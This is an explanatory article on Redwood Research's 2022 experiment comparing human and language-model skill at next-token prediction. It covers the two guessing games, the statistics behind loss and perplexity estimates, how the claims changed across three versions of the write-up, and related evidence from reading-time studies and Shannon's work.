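# Redwood Research's 2022 experiment comparing humans and language models at next-token prediction

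## The question and the project that tested it

In August 2022 Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and Lawrence Chan of Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI safety, reported an experiment comparing how well people and language models predict the next word, or fragment of a word, on an ordinary web page. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reported that the models did better. Even a model of roughly the size and quality of GPT-1, the first in OpenAI's GPT series, beat almost all the participants. The experiment used two online games. In one, players named the fragment they thought most likely to come next, and were right about 29% of the time. In the other, they judged how much likelier one candidate was than another.

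### Tokens, accuracy, loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare surname may be split into several. The models in the Redwood experiment had a vocabulary of about fifty thousand tokens. In next-token prediction, a model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting it to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. To generate text, they use the model's probabilities to pick a token, add it to the text, and repeat the process.

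Top-1 accuracy, one of two common ways to score a predictor, is the share of positions at which the token the predictor considers most likely is the one that follows. It is easy to collect from people because it needs only one guess per position, but it ignores how much probability the predictor gave each token. Someone who gave the right token 40% and a wrong one 41% scores zero at that position, the same as someone who never thought of the right token.

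Loss takes in more. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually follows. With p₁, …, p_N for those probabilities at N positions, and logarithms to base 2 so that the answer comes out in bits,

L = −(1/N) × (log₂ p₁ + … + log₂ p_N), and perplexity = 2^L.

Suppose a predictor gives the true token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 on three occasions. The individual losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the average loss is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4. This means the predictor did as well as if it had given equal probability to four tokens, including the true one, each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that the predictor was always certain and always right. Now add a fourth occasion on which the predictor gives the true token a probability of only 1/1024. The loss on that token is 10 bits, which raises the average to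 4 bits and the perplexity to 16. Loss therefore depends heavily on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, and a person with a good feel for language will still have a bad loss if they are overconfident.

Perplexity also depends on the unit of prediction and on the text. If a word consists of two tokens and the predictor's perplexity is 4 on each, its perplexity on the word is 16. Legal boilerplate is easier to predict than a poem, for humans and models alike. Two perplexities can show which predictor is better only if they were measured on the same sort of text, split into the same kind of units. Most of the problems with the older comparisons come from differences in text or units.

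### Why the training task is a separate question

In 2022 people still outperformed language models at many useful tasks, such as writing code and answering questions. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), the paper that grew out of the August post, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues argued that these tasks are not a fair way to compare the two, because the models were not explicitly trained on them and gained any skill at them as a by-product of learning to predict the next token.

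Writing and prediction also require different skills. A restaurant reviewer needs only one good way to finish a sentence, while someone predicting a stranger's review has to spread probability over all the ways the stranger might finish it, including different dishes, "tasty" or "delicious", a spelling mistake, or the start of an advertisement. Someone might therefore be good at one task and poor at the other. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, wrote worse prose than most people, but that did not show whether the model or people would be better at prediction.

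Picking the texts by hand doesn't help either. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledged that passages can be constructed on which people beat any language model, and they named a set of mathematics problems as a narrow dataset where people were well ahead. But they could not find a like-for-like comparison on text that nobody had chosen for the purpose. They took their own text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

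### Earlier figures that favoured people

The most widely circulated figure for human perplexity came from a slide in *Numenta Research Meeting* (Omohundro, 2020), a talk reviewing OpenAI's new model GPT-3. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the talk on 1 July 2020 at Numenta, a company that studies the brain and machine intelligence. The slide put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. An answer to the question *Where is human level on text prediction? (GPTs task)* on the discussion site LessWrong repeated both numbers, along with 35.8 for GPT-2. Together, the three numbers suggest that the models were approaching human performance but were still some way from it.

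The three numbers are not directly comparable because they come from two different benchmarks. The model figures are perplexities per word on the Penn Tree Bank, an old collection of text that researchers use as a benchmark. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports 20.50 on it. The human figure is for the One Billion Word corpus, on which OpenAI did not test GPT-3 because too much of it was in the model's training data. Shlegeris and colleagues considered the mismatch between benchmarks the smaller fault. GPT-2 had done slightly worse on One Billion Word than on the Penn Tree Bank, so there was no reason to think that switching benchmarks would have brought GPT-3 down towards 12.

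They called the other fault fatal. The human perplexity estimate of 12 came from a 2017 paper by Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues, in which, according to Shlegeris and colleagues, nobody predicted a word. Shen's participants rated sentences from 0, clearly inhuman, to 3, clearly human. The researchers divided the number of sentences rated 3 by the number rated 0 to get a "human judgment score", and fitted a cubic curve relating that score to perplexity across their language models. The best model was a small LSTM, a type of neural network common before current designs. They then extended the curve far beyond that model to the score representing people, and took the perplexity at that point.

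A cubic has four free coefficients, so it can fit the models in the sample and still take almost any value beyond them. The estimate of 12 therefore depends as much on the choice of curve as on anything about humans. Even with a better curve, the method would rest on the assumption that a system whose sentences look as human as ours must also predict as well as we do, and whether those two abilities go together was the question in doubt.

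The second figure came from OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, which included a table of benchmark results with a column for human performance. For LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the table gave a perplexity of "~1–2" for humans and 8.6 for GPT-2. OpenAI cited no source for the human figure. GPT-3 later reached 3.0 without seeing worked examples. The same table lists human performance as "unknown" for the Penn Tree Bank, the benchmark used for the model numbers on Omohundro's slide.

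Shlegeris and colleagues followed a suggestion by the writer Gwern that OpenAI had made an educated guess based on how LAMBADA was built. The construction makes that plausible. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, started with passages from unpublished novels and discarded any whose last word was given a probability of at least 0.00175 by any of four language models. They showed each remaining passage to one person and, if that person guessed the last word exactly, to a second. If the second person also succeeded, up to ten more people saw only the final sentence and had three guesses each. The passage was kept only if all of them failed. About one in 25 candidate passages remained.

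So people do well on LAMBADA, and the models of the day did badly, because the researchers removed nearly all the passages on which people did badly and those that the models predicted easily. A perplexity between 1 and 2 applies only to the passages that were left. The first step with human readers removed 84 to 86% of the candidates, which means that a single reader with the whole passage got the last word right only about one time in seven. Those candidates were harder than average, since the easy ones had already been removed, but that result is still far from near-certainty. In more than 80% of the remaining passages, the answer had already appeared earlier in the passage, compared with fewer than 15% of the candidates, and almost half of the answers are proper nouns. Even a properly measured human score on such a set would therefore be a poor guide to how well people predict web pages,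 where most tokens are nothing like a character's name repeated from a few sentences earlier.

### What was already known

Shlegeris and colleagues had heard from people in natural language processing that models' superiority at this task was widely acknowledged in the field, and they did not present their result as a discovery. They also pointed to an answer to the same LessWrong question by a user called FactorialCode, who considered GPT-3 already "well into the superhuman realm". FactorialCode started from GPT-3's loss of about 1.73 natural-log units per token. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits, and dividing again by roughly four characters per token gives 0.62 bits per character. A paper on the entropy of printed English put the lower bound for people between 0.65 and 1.10. FactorialCode's estimate was a good guess, but the margin at the bottom of that range is thin, and the two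 figures come from different texts, the same flaw as in Omohundro's slide.

Direct measurements existed too, though not on web text. The closest was a neuroscience study by Ariel Goldstein and colleagues, in which the pooled guesses of fifty people had a top-1 accuracy of 28% on a podcast transcript, compared with 36% for GPT-2. In a 1997 study by Owens and colleagues that compared eight people with a simple statistical model, the people were right 26% of the time, but they were filling gaps in a text and could see the words that came after. Shlegeris and colleagues claimed to add a comparison on ordinary web text in which people and models faced the same items. They thought it worth publishing mainly because incorrect claims that contradicted their results were still circulating.

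Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, now more or less take for granted that language models predict words better than people do. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that the models have become too good at prediction to serve as models of a human reader. They attribute this to memory. A child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, and a model can also recall exactly what appeared many pages earlier. Much of their evidence is indirect and comes from how long readers spend on each word, measured by eye movements and keystrokes, rather than from a guessing game. Since about 2022, researchers have found that stronger models expect the coming words more than these reading times suggest that readers do.

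### The people and the three versions

Human loss is hard to measure directly because nobody can write down probabilities for fifty thousand tokens. The older method in psychology, the cloze task, asks many people to complete a sentence and counts their answers, but Oh and Linzen note that distinguishing the probabilities of two unlikely words would take many millions of participants. Loss depends heavily on such words, because the token that actually comes next is often one that few people would name. Redwood therefore ran two games. The first measured only top-1 accuracy. The second tried to estimate perplexity from comparisons between pairs of tokens, an approach based on a suggestion by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He and Adam Scherlis helped with some of the details.

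Shlegeris wrote the web application for the first game. Roger wrote the code for the second, did most of the analysis and wrote up the mathematics, and Chan looked into earlier measurements. In their opening note to the August post, they described the work as "more like a side-project than a core research project" and said they were fairly confident in it but had not thoroughly reviewed all of it. Roger later called it "a 3-week project" and himself "a very inexperienced researcher at the time". The project was still relevant to Redwood's main work, because the group was trying to explain how models like these work internally.

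The write-up exists in three versions, whose claims differ slightly. The August 2022 post, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, claimed that people are consistently worse than "even small models" such as Fairseq-125M, which has 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Euan McLean then adapted the post into a paper, which appeared on the preprint server arXiv in December 2022 with Shlegeris, Roger and Chan as co-authors. By then Roger was at the École Polytechnique, and Chan and McLean were at FAR AI, another safety research group. The paper's abstract instead named GPT3-Ada, with 350 million parameters, as the small model. The title also changed, from "seem to be much better" to "are better".

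The third version, *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, came out in July 2024 after peer review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Its title still includes "are better", but in the abstract Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2024) now say that people do worse than "relatively small" models such as GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B. GPT-Neo-1.3B has ten times as many parameters as the model in the post. After doing the further analysis that the reviewers had asked for, Roger thought the original results had been "slightly overstated".

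## The first game: guessing the next token

In the first game, players saw the beginning of a random text from OpenWebText and typed the single token they thought most likely to come next. The website then showed them the true token, whether or not they had guessed it, and they guessed the next one. They continued through the text this way, with one more token of context for each guess.

For both humans and models, a guess counted only if it matched the next token exactly. In the comments on the August post by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, a reader who had tried the game for about 20 minutes put their own score at 20% or worse and listed some near misses. They had guessed "sincere" instead of "congratulations", "deserved" instead of "earned", "drive" instead of "dedication", and "Vice" instead of "President". The reader had clearly understood the text but scored nothing for these guesses.

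Sixty people took part. Some were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, and the others belonged to a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. Redwood paid them $30 an hour. Together they made 18,530 guesses, an average of about 310 each, although 22 people made fewer than 50.

Players could not enter tokens that are invisible on the screen, such as line breaks, or tokens that hold only part of an unusual character. Shlegeris and colleagues excluded the questions with such tokens as answers, which were 6.3% of the total. This makes little difference to the result, since counting them all as wrong would have lowered the players' average by about two percentage points.

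### The scores

The players were right 29% of the time. The figure was 30% for the 38 who gave at least 50 answers. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens, which took them roughly five hours, or about half a minute per guess. Their scores were 26, 26, 27, 28, 31, 31 and 32%.

Those seven scores average just under 29%, so the people who played longest were no better than the rest. There is also little sign that some of the seven were better than others. Someone with a true success rate of 29% who makes 500 guesses will typically score about two points above or below that by luck, and the best and worst of seven equally good players could easily end up six points apart. Low effort probably doesn't explain the scores, since some came from Redwood staff and advisers whom Shlegeris and his co-authors considered very motivated.

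The human figures are the same in all three versions of the write-up, but the model figures are not.

| Version | GPT-3 | Smallest model compared | Players who beat that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, August 2022 | 49% | Fairseq-125M | One, on 70 guesses |
| Shlegeris and colleagues, December 2022 | 56% | GPT-3 Ada (350 million parameters) | None |
| Shlegeris and colleagues, July 2024 | 56% | GPT-Neo-125M | None |

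Shlegeris and his co-authors did not say why GPT-3's score went up by seven points or why they changed the small model twice. The change in score hardly affects the comparison between people and GPT-3, because the gap is 20 points with the lower score and 27 with the higher. The changes of small model matter more, because the claim about small models depends on which one is meant. The one player who beat Fairseq-125M made only 70 guesses. Luck can easily move a score by five points or more over so few guesses, so this result is weak evidence that people can match a model of this size.

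### Memorised text and awkward tokens

In response to the reviewers' requests, Roger checked two ways the comparison might have been unfair to the players. One was that the models might have memorised some of the text. EleutherAI had trained its GPT-Neo and GPT-J models on the Pile, a very large public collection of text that may include some of the web pages used in the game. A model trained on a page could be recalling it instead of predicting it.

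If recall were important, the models should do better on passages from their training data than on passages held back from it. Roger took 1,024 random passages of each kind from the Pile and measured the models' accuracy on the first 256 tokens of each. GPT-Neo-125M correctly predicted 48.1% of the training tokens and 48.3% of the held-back ones. For GPT-Neo-1.3B the figures were 54.5% and 54.7%, and for GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, 57.9% and 58.0%. The margin of error on each figure is about 0.9 points, so the models showed no sign of an advantage on familiar text.

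The perplexity results from the same test are less clear. All three models had lower perplexity on the training passages. GPT-Neo-125M, for example, scored 22.8 on them and 29.3 on the held-back passages, but the second figure has a margin of plus or minus 11, which is wide enough to cover the difference. Roger did not include GPT-3 in the test, so it provides no direct evidence about that model. Still, memorisation looks like a poor explanation for such a large gap in the top-1 game.

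Tokenization, the way text is divided into tokens, was a more serious problem. The players had not studied how GPT-2's vocabulary divides words. The website helped by rejecting entries that were not tokens, but a player who correctly expected a long or rare word still had to work out its first fragment. Spaces are also part of tokens, and one commenter who had played the game reported making "lots of mistakes by missing spaces and punctuation". Models avoid this problem because they are trained on text divided in this way.

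To see how much this mattered, Shlegeris and colleagues recalculated the players' and models' accuracy on single-word tokens only. They kept a token if it began with a space, otherwise contained only letters, and was followed by another token that began with a space. This removed word fragments, numbers and punctuation marks, along with any word directly before a comma or full stop. The gap between players and models was considerably smaller on the remaining 62% of the data.

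The players' overall score was 29%, so they could have guessed at most about 47% of these words correctly, even if they missed every token that the filter removed. The true figure must be lower, since they surely got some of the removed tokens, such as commas, right.

It is hard to say how much of the narrowing is due to tokenization, because the filter may itself favour people. Shlegeris and his co-authors gave two possible reasons. People may tend to guess whole words, in which case the filter keeps the positions where that habit helps them and discards those where it hurts. The filter also removes many rare proper nouns, which tend to be split into several tokens. Models have far more information than any person about how often such names occur. This is a real advantage that has nothing to do with knowing where words are split, so leaving out the names understates the models' lead.

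Scoring the models on whole words would avoid this. A model's probability for a two-token word is its probability for the first token multiplied by its probability for the second given the first. A commenter on the August post suggested this kind of conversion. Players could then type ordinary words, and the names could stay in.

In a comment under the post by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, Roger made the point more strongly than the paper does. He called tokenization "a big reason" for the players' poor results and was no longer sure that a model as small as GPT-2 small was clearly ahead of people. He remained confident that the smallest models people actually use to generate text, such as StableLM-1.6B, with 1.6 billion parameters, were ahead.

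Two older studies that didn't use Redwood's game make it hard to believe that people would score 50% with a better interface. People scored 28% in Goldstein and colleagues' podcast study and 26% in Owens and colleagues' gap-filling study, even with some help that Redwood's players lacked. The podcast study pooled people's guesses, which normally does better than a typical member of the group, and Owens's participants predicted whole words with the later text in view. A transcript of speech may be harder to predict than a web page, so the scores aren't exactly comparable. GPT-2 beat people by only eight points in the podcast study, though, a much smaller lead than language models had in Redwood's game.

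### Whether practice would close the gap

One commenter argued that human ability at a game shouldn't be judged by beginners, and compared the experiment with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Those players had trained for years and were the best of a large population. Redwood's players had no comparable training or selection, while the models had been trained almost entirely to predict tokens.

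One commenter in the thread agreed that it would be interesting to see how good people could get if the game were a competitive sport, but guessed that the best players would still be worse than GPT-3, and was unsure about GPT-2. Another commenter proposed a smaller test, in which people would practise for a few days and researchers would measure how much each doubling of practice time improved their scores, then extrapolate.

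The only evidence on this from the game itself comes from the seven long players, and it is limited. Their scores average all their guesses, including the early ones, so they could hide some improvement. Five hours is also very little compared with a Go professional's training. The scores do rule out a quick jump once someone has got used to the website, since the best of the seven was still 17 points behind the lower of the two GPT-3 figures.

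Shlegeris and colleagues thought, sensibly, that some people might beat GPT-2 small or even GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but that even the best human was very unlikely to beat a much larger model. The possibility of beating GPT-Neo-1.3B fits a little awkwardly with their abstract, where they describe people as consistently worse than that model. The two statements are compatible if the abstract refers only to how people performed when tested, without further practice.

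### Whether the brain predicts better than the player

Jacob Cannell, who commented on the August post, thought the problem went well beyond a lack of practice. He argued that much of the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input, and that during reading the language areas probably compute something like probabilities for the next word. He said the game can't measure these directly and instead tests whether a person can consciously access them, turn them into an answer and enter it on a website, which is a new and much more complicated task.

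Cannell imagined connecting GPT-3 to a robot with a camera and asking it to play the same game by looking at the screen, without further training. It would fail completely, but nobody would conclude that GPT-3 was bad at predicting text. He thought the human brain was probably at least as good at this as the language models of 2022, and possibly much better. He agreed that enough practice might let people use this ability, but expected the experiment to be expensive.

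Some commenters questioned whether this matters. One said the same complaint would apply to almost any contest between people and machines, since AlphaGo would also have struggled if it had needed to recognise the board through a camera and move the stones. Another gave the example of a calculator, which receives numbers directly instead of having to read them. People still rely on calculators for arithmetic, because how well each side does through the interface that suits it is what counts in practice. Cannell answered that readers cared about this game only as a guide to how well the brain handles language, and he thought it was a very bad one.

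The two sides were partly talking about different things. The robot example doesn't count against the claim that a person trying to predict a web page will do worse than a model. But the game can't establish that nothing in a human head predicts text as well as GPT-3 does.

Cannell's separate argument for his own estimate of the brain's ability is weaker. He reasoned that both brains and models acquire skills such as reading, writing and mathematics by learning to predict, so people, who were better than GPT-3 at those skills, were probably better at the prediction too. Another commenter objected that people can become good at mathematics without being extraordinarily good at predicting internet text. A third suggested that people may be much better than GPT-3 at predicting things that matter in life, such as what a speaker means or what mood they are in, but much worse at predicting less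 important details, such as which of several equivalent phrasings a stranger will choose. Perplexity gives a lot of weight to phrasing, so on this view no circuit in the brain need outperform GPT-3 on perplexity. Cannell partly accepted this, agreeing that perplexity might not be the best measure.

He also proposed estimating the brain's hidden perplexity by testing people on a wide range of language tasks and working out what perplexity a language model with the same scores would have. This method has the same weakness as Shen and colleagues' estimate of 12, since it assumes that a relationship found among language models also holds for people.

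Even the premise that the brain computes next-word probabilities is less settled than Cannell suggested when he called it "basically just a known fact". Predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting and then correcting itself, is one of the most prominent in neuroscience. But Antonello warns in *Language Models*, a commentary in *eLife*, that brain recordings can appear to contain information about a coming word even when the brain hasn't predicted it. Because some words tend to follow others, brain activity that reflects only the words already heard will also correlate with the words likely to come next.

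Cannell's objection also applies less to the first game than to the second. He said players had to extract a set of probabilities from their heads and calculate with them. A player in the first game only has to come up with one word, which is close to what people do when they finish someone else's sentence.

### Evidence from reading times

One way around the problem of access is to time people as they read, without asking them to guess. People read predictable words faster, so the reading times that Oh and Linzen review give some indication of how strongly readers expected each word. For the keystroke data, readers press a key to reveal each new word.

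Researchers then take a language model's probability for each word in the text and convert it to surprisal, which is another name for the loss on a single word. They fit one statistical model that predicts reading times from baseline factors and another that also includes surprisal. The improvement in fit shows how closely the language model's predictions match the readers'.

In earlier studies, language models that predicted text more accurately also explained people's reading times better, but with stronger models the relationship reversed. If people predicted text at least as well as the best models, the fit to reading times should have kept improving. Oh and Linzen show both the improvement and the reversal in two datasets, one of key-press times for stories and expository articles and one of eye movements for newspaper editorials. Earlier work by Oh and Schuler found the best fit in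 models trained on about two billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models are trained on.

The reversal helps answer Cannell's objection because adults have practised reading for most of their lives. The readers did not have to learn an unfamiliar game or report probabilities. If the brain were making excellent predictions that people could not put into words, one would expect those predictions to speed up reading, but the readers in these studies are slower than such predictions would make them.

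Oh and Linzen attribute the gap partly to models' long-term memory of their training text, which matters most clearly when a prediction depends on facts. They give the example of a sentence saying that Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo. A reader who has never learned this, or has forgotten it, can't predict the last word, but a large model very probably can. One analysis of reading times found that models predicted proper names much better than readers did, and that the mismatch was worse for larger models. This is consistent with Shlegeris and colleagues' suspicion that removing rare names had helped their players. Specialist texts provide similar evidence. Training a model on some biology or physics makes its predictions better match how experts in those subjects read, but training it on too much makes the match worse.

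Short-term memory of the text matters too. When a text repeats a passage, language models built on the transformer, as most now are, give the repeated words probabilities close to one. People predict these words less accurately, and their reading speeds up less the second time than it would if they remembered the passage word for word. In several studies, restricting a model's access to earlier words made its probabilities match human reading times better, as one would expect if memory matters.

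This evidence about the brain is still indirect, because reading time measures effort, and effort has causes other than surprise. "The old man the boat" is hard to read because "man" turns out to be the verb, and people slow down on such sentences far more than model probabilities imply. Oh and Linzen think that models may cope better because they can track several readings of a sentence at once. But part of the human delay could equally come from reinterpreting the sentence, which is a different process from predicting the next word. A worse fit to reading times therefore does not directly measure how much worse people are than models at prediction, and the point where the fit peaks does not identify the smallest model that beats people.

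The memory explanation is less certain than the rise and fall itself. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence for it "observational and preliminary", because most of the studies used ordinary texts and did not vary what readers knew or had to remember. They propose testing the role of long-term memory by recording how people read sentences about real people and places, then asking each reader which of the facts they already knew.

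## The second game: estimating human perplexity

A person's loss at one position depends only on the probability they gave the token that came next. Asking for that probability directly would reveal the token, and nobody can state probabilities for all fifty thousand possible tokens beforehand. In the second game, Redwood instead showed players two tokens, one of which was the true next token, and asked how likely each was relative to the other. With enough of these comparisons, Redwood could estimate the probability it needed.

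A screenshot in the 2024 paper by Shlegeris and colleagues shows a news story from Maggie Valley, North Carolina, that stops after "marketing director for the". The player chooses between "Prairie" and "Hay", which is presumably the first piece of Haywood, the name of the county, by selecting one of 11 probabilities: 1%, 99% and the multiples of ten in between.

### From comparisons to a probability

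Let h(x) be the probability that a person gives token x in some context, and let y be the true token. If the person gives y an 80% chance against x, then h(x)/h(y) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. All the probabilities h(x) add up to one, so the ratios for the whole vocabulary, including y itself, add up to 1/h(y):

sum over all x of h(x)/h(y) = 1/h(y).

In a language with only three tokens, A, B and C, a person might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If A is the true token, dividing each probability by A's gives ratios of 1, 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 2, and 1/2 is 0.5, the probability the person gave A.

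With a real vocabulary, this would still take fifty thousand comparisons per position. But a few likely tokens make up most of the sum, so Redwood used importance sampling, which estimates a large sum from a few terms drawn with known probabilities. Redwood drew the tokens to compare with the true one from the predictions of GPT-2 small, the reference model. Dividing each ratio by g(x), the probability of drawing token x, corrects for some tokens being drawn more often than others.

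Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The corrected ratios are 1/0.6 = 1.67, 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 0.4/0.1 = 4. Over many draws, A comes up 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, so the corrected ratios average 2, the same as the full sum.

Shlegeris and colleagues then multiplied every term by g(y), the reference model's probability for the true token. In the example, the terms become 1, 1.2 and 2.4, with an average of 1.2. This equals g(y)/h(y), or 0.6/0.5, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.26. The person's loss on this token is therefore 0.26 bits higher than the reference model's (1 bit compared with 0.74). Over many positions,

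human loss − reference loss ≈ average over positions of log₂ [average over draws of (g(y)/g(x)) × (h(x)/h(y))].

Adding the reference model's loss, which is easy to measure, to the difference between the two losses gives the human loss, and raising 2 to that power gives the perplexity. Some positions are hard for everyone, and working with the difference reduces the noise they add to the result. Wherever the person and the reference model agree, each term is exactly 1, however hard the text is.

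With too few draws, the method can make a person look like a better predictor than they are. C has about a one in three chance of never coming up in ten draws. If A and B then come up in their usual two-to-one proportion, the average is 1.07 instead of 1.2. The estimate of the person's probability for A rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, and their estimated loss falls from 1 bit to 0.83.

### A scoring rule that asks for the wrong answer

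The site told players that one of the two tokens came from the original text and the other from a language model. A clever player would use this information. If the person in the example sees A and C and knows how the reference model draws its tokens, the chance that the text continued with A and the model drew C is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The player should answer that A is the real token with a probability of 0.05/0.17, or 29%. But the formula requires the probability based only on the player's own predictions, before accounting for how the tokens were chosen, which is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. A player who thought the model's tokens were indistinguishable from real ones would answer 50% every time, which would tell Redwood nothing about the player's predictions.

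Redwood dealt with this by changing how players earned points. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the player gave the real token, multiplied by the reference model's probability for that token. If the player answers p for A, the expected reward is proportional to

0.05 × 0.6 × log p + 0.12 × 0.1 × log(1 − p) = 0.03 log p + 0.012 log(1 − p).

This is highest when p = 0.03/0.042, or 71%. The same holds for any pair of tokens, because the product of the two reference probabilities appears in both terms and cancels. Players therefore don't need to know about the reference model. The site also multiplied the points by 1,000 and shifted them so that an answer of 50% always scored zero.

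The rule works only if players follow it, which Shlegeris and colleagues called "a questionable assumption". The instructions were to play as if the wrong token had been drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. But the question on the screen was how confident players were that token A was "the one that appeared in the original text", and the literal answer is 29%.

Comments on the August 2022 post by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues suggest that some players were confused. One lost their lead by guessing that the model wouldn't predict a typo, though the rule was supposed to make such reasoning unnecessary. Another gave a correct answer with 99% confidence, earned only two points, and wrongly concluded that the token must have been easy for the model to predict too. Under the published formula, so small a reward means that the reference model gave the true token a very low probability. A third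 player lost 400 points on a single answer of 30%. One of the experimenters replied that such a loss was expected when the reference model gave the true token a very high probability, and apologised for a bug that had shown the player feedback on a different sentence.

### The players and the result

Fifty-four people took part, again from Redwood's staff and the Bountied Rationality group. Redwood paid them $15 for a set of questions. Nineteen people finished a set of 40 questions, giving 760 answers, and 11 finished a set of 80, giving 880. These answers make up all 1,640 comparisons in the analysis, so the result comes from at most 30 people.

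The questions covered 120 pairs of a context and a true token. Each context started at the beginning of a web page and was at most 120 tokens long, to save reading time. The models answered the same comparisons, and Redwood estimated their perplexities with the same formula. The models were the reference model (117 million parameters), GPT-2 medium (345 million), and a two-layer model (14 million) that Redwood had trained on OpenWebText as a minimal example.

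People did worse than all the models. The August post said that they were worse than "even a toy 2-layer model", and Shlegeris and colleagues repeated the claim in the December 2022 version. The two-layer model is a poor predictor. Its true loss is 1.3 bits higher than GPT-2 small's, which makes its perplexity about two and a half times as high. In the 2024 version, Shlegeris and colleagues replaced the two-layer model in this claim with GPT-2 small, which made the claim about people much weaker.

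The error bars reflect only variation among the 120 pairs. They are probably too narrow, because 80 of the pairs came from just eight web pages, and positions on the same page are likely to be similar in difficulty. A few bad players don't explain the result, though. Shlegeris and colleagues recalculated it 100 times, leaving out a random half of the players each time, and people still did worse than the models. Keeping only the 84 pairs in which the true token was a whole word did not change the ranking either.

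### Which way the errors point

Having too few draws makes every predictor except the reference model look better than it is. To measure this error, Shlegeris and colleagues used the method to estimate the losses of the two-layer model and GPT-2 medium, then compared the estimates with the true losses. With about 40 draws per context, the estimates were up to 0.5 bits too low. They considered this acceptable because the gaps between people and models were much larger. But the game had only about ten draws per context, so the error for people could well have been more than 0.5 bits. If this were the only problem, the true human perplexity would be higher than the estimate.

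Other errors make people score worse than they should. One comes from the limited choice of answers. Suppose the reference model gives the true token a probability of 50% and the wrong one 0.1%, and the player agrees exactly. The player would answer 99.8% but can't go above 99%, so the term in the average comes out at about 5 when it should be 1.

To make the comparison fairer, Redwood also calculated the models' results after rounding their answers to the same 11 values. For the 2024 paper, Roger tried coarser rounding, down to only 20%, 50% and 80%. This made the models' perplexity much worse but hardly affected people's, so the models' fine distinctions evidently carried information that people's did not. Roger suggested that this might be one reason for the very high human perplexity.

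A commenter who played the 40-question set came to a similar view. They scored 747 points, compared with −55 for the two-layer model, 755 for GPT-2 small and 866 for GPT-2 medium. They said they usually knew which token was likelier but found it harder to decide how confident to be. They lost the most points when they failed to tell a 99% case from a 90% one. They thought a skilled forecaster with poor language skills would easily beat someone with excellent language skills and average calibration.

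One person's score is anecdotal, and another commenter scored 175 when the two-layer model scored 921. Unlike the perplexity estimate, the scores also give extra weight to tokens to which the reference model assigned high probability. Still, the first player's result shows that a person can nearly match GPT-2 small at this game on a good run.

### One distribution for everybody

The formula assumes that all players assign the same probabilities. The August post called this assumption "dubious", but it was necessary because no player answered enough questions about any one context for a separate estimate. Redwood averaged ratios from different players as if one person had supplied them all.

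The formula penalises people for disagreeing with each other. Suppose one player gives the true token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.05. Their losses are 1 bit and 4.3 bits, an average of about 2.7. The formula averages the inverses of the probabilities instead. These are 2 and 20, so the average is 11, which corresponds to a probability of 0.09 and a loss of 3.5 bits. The disagreement alone adds 0.8 bits, and more comparisons would not remove it. A model has only one set of probabilities, so this penalty doesn't apply to it.

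A confident mistake distorts the estimate more. Suppose the reference model gives the true token and each of ten wrong ones a probability of 5%, and ten players make one comparison each. If they all give the true token a 90% chance, every ratio is 1/9, and the estimated human probability is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. If one of them answers 1% instead, that player's ratio is 99, the average ratio rises to 10, and the estimated probability falls to 0.005. That one answer raises the loss on this token from 1.2 bits to 7.6.

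Spread over 120 pairs, one such mistake adds only 0.05 bits. But one in every five pairs would add 1.3 bits, as much as the difference between the two-layer model and GPT-2 small. That would take a confident mistake in just 2% of the answers. Some of these mistakes would be real failures of prediction, which would lose a model points too. Others would come from misreading the scoring rule or clicking on the wrong side of the scale. Because the average includes both kinds, the comparison with the two-layer model is weak evidence about how well people predict text. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledged that poor calibration was probably part of the reason for the high human perplexity.

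### Older estimates from letters and bets

The August post also noted that its result did not fit the best-known measurement of this kind, which gave a lower perplexity for people. In 1951 Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had people guess each letter of a text in turn until they got it right. In one example with 102 letters and spaces, the first guess was right 79 times and only eight characters took more than five guesses. Shannon used the numbers of guesses to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At 4.5 characters per token, the average in Redwood's texts, this is a perplexity of about 7 to 60 per token.

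Several factors may explain this. Shannon's main experiment used a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and he found that people did somewhat worse on newspaper writing than on ordinary literary English. His text also had no punctuation or capital letters, and the guesser could consult a dictionary and tables of common words and letter combinations. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) says Shannon's acknowledgements suggest that his wife was one of the subjects. The August post named the engineer Bernard Oliver as the other, and suggested that the two may have been better at the task than Redwood's players or had more practice.

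The most important difference may be that Shannon never asked for a probability. His subjects only put their guesses in order, so overconfidence could not hurt them. He then worked out from the results how often a first or second guess was right.

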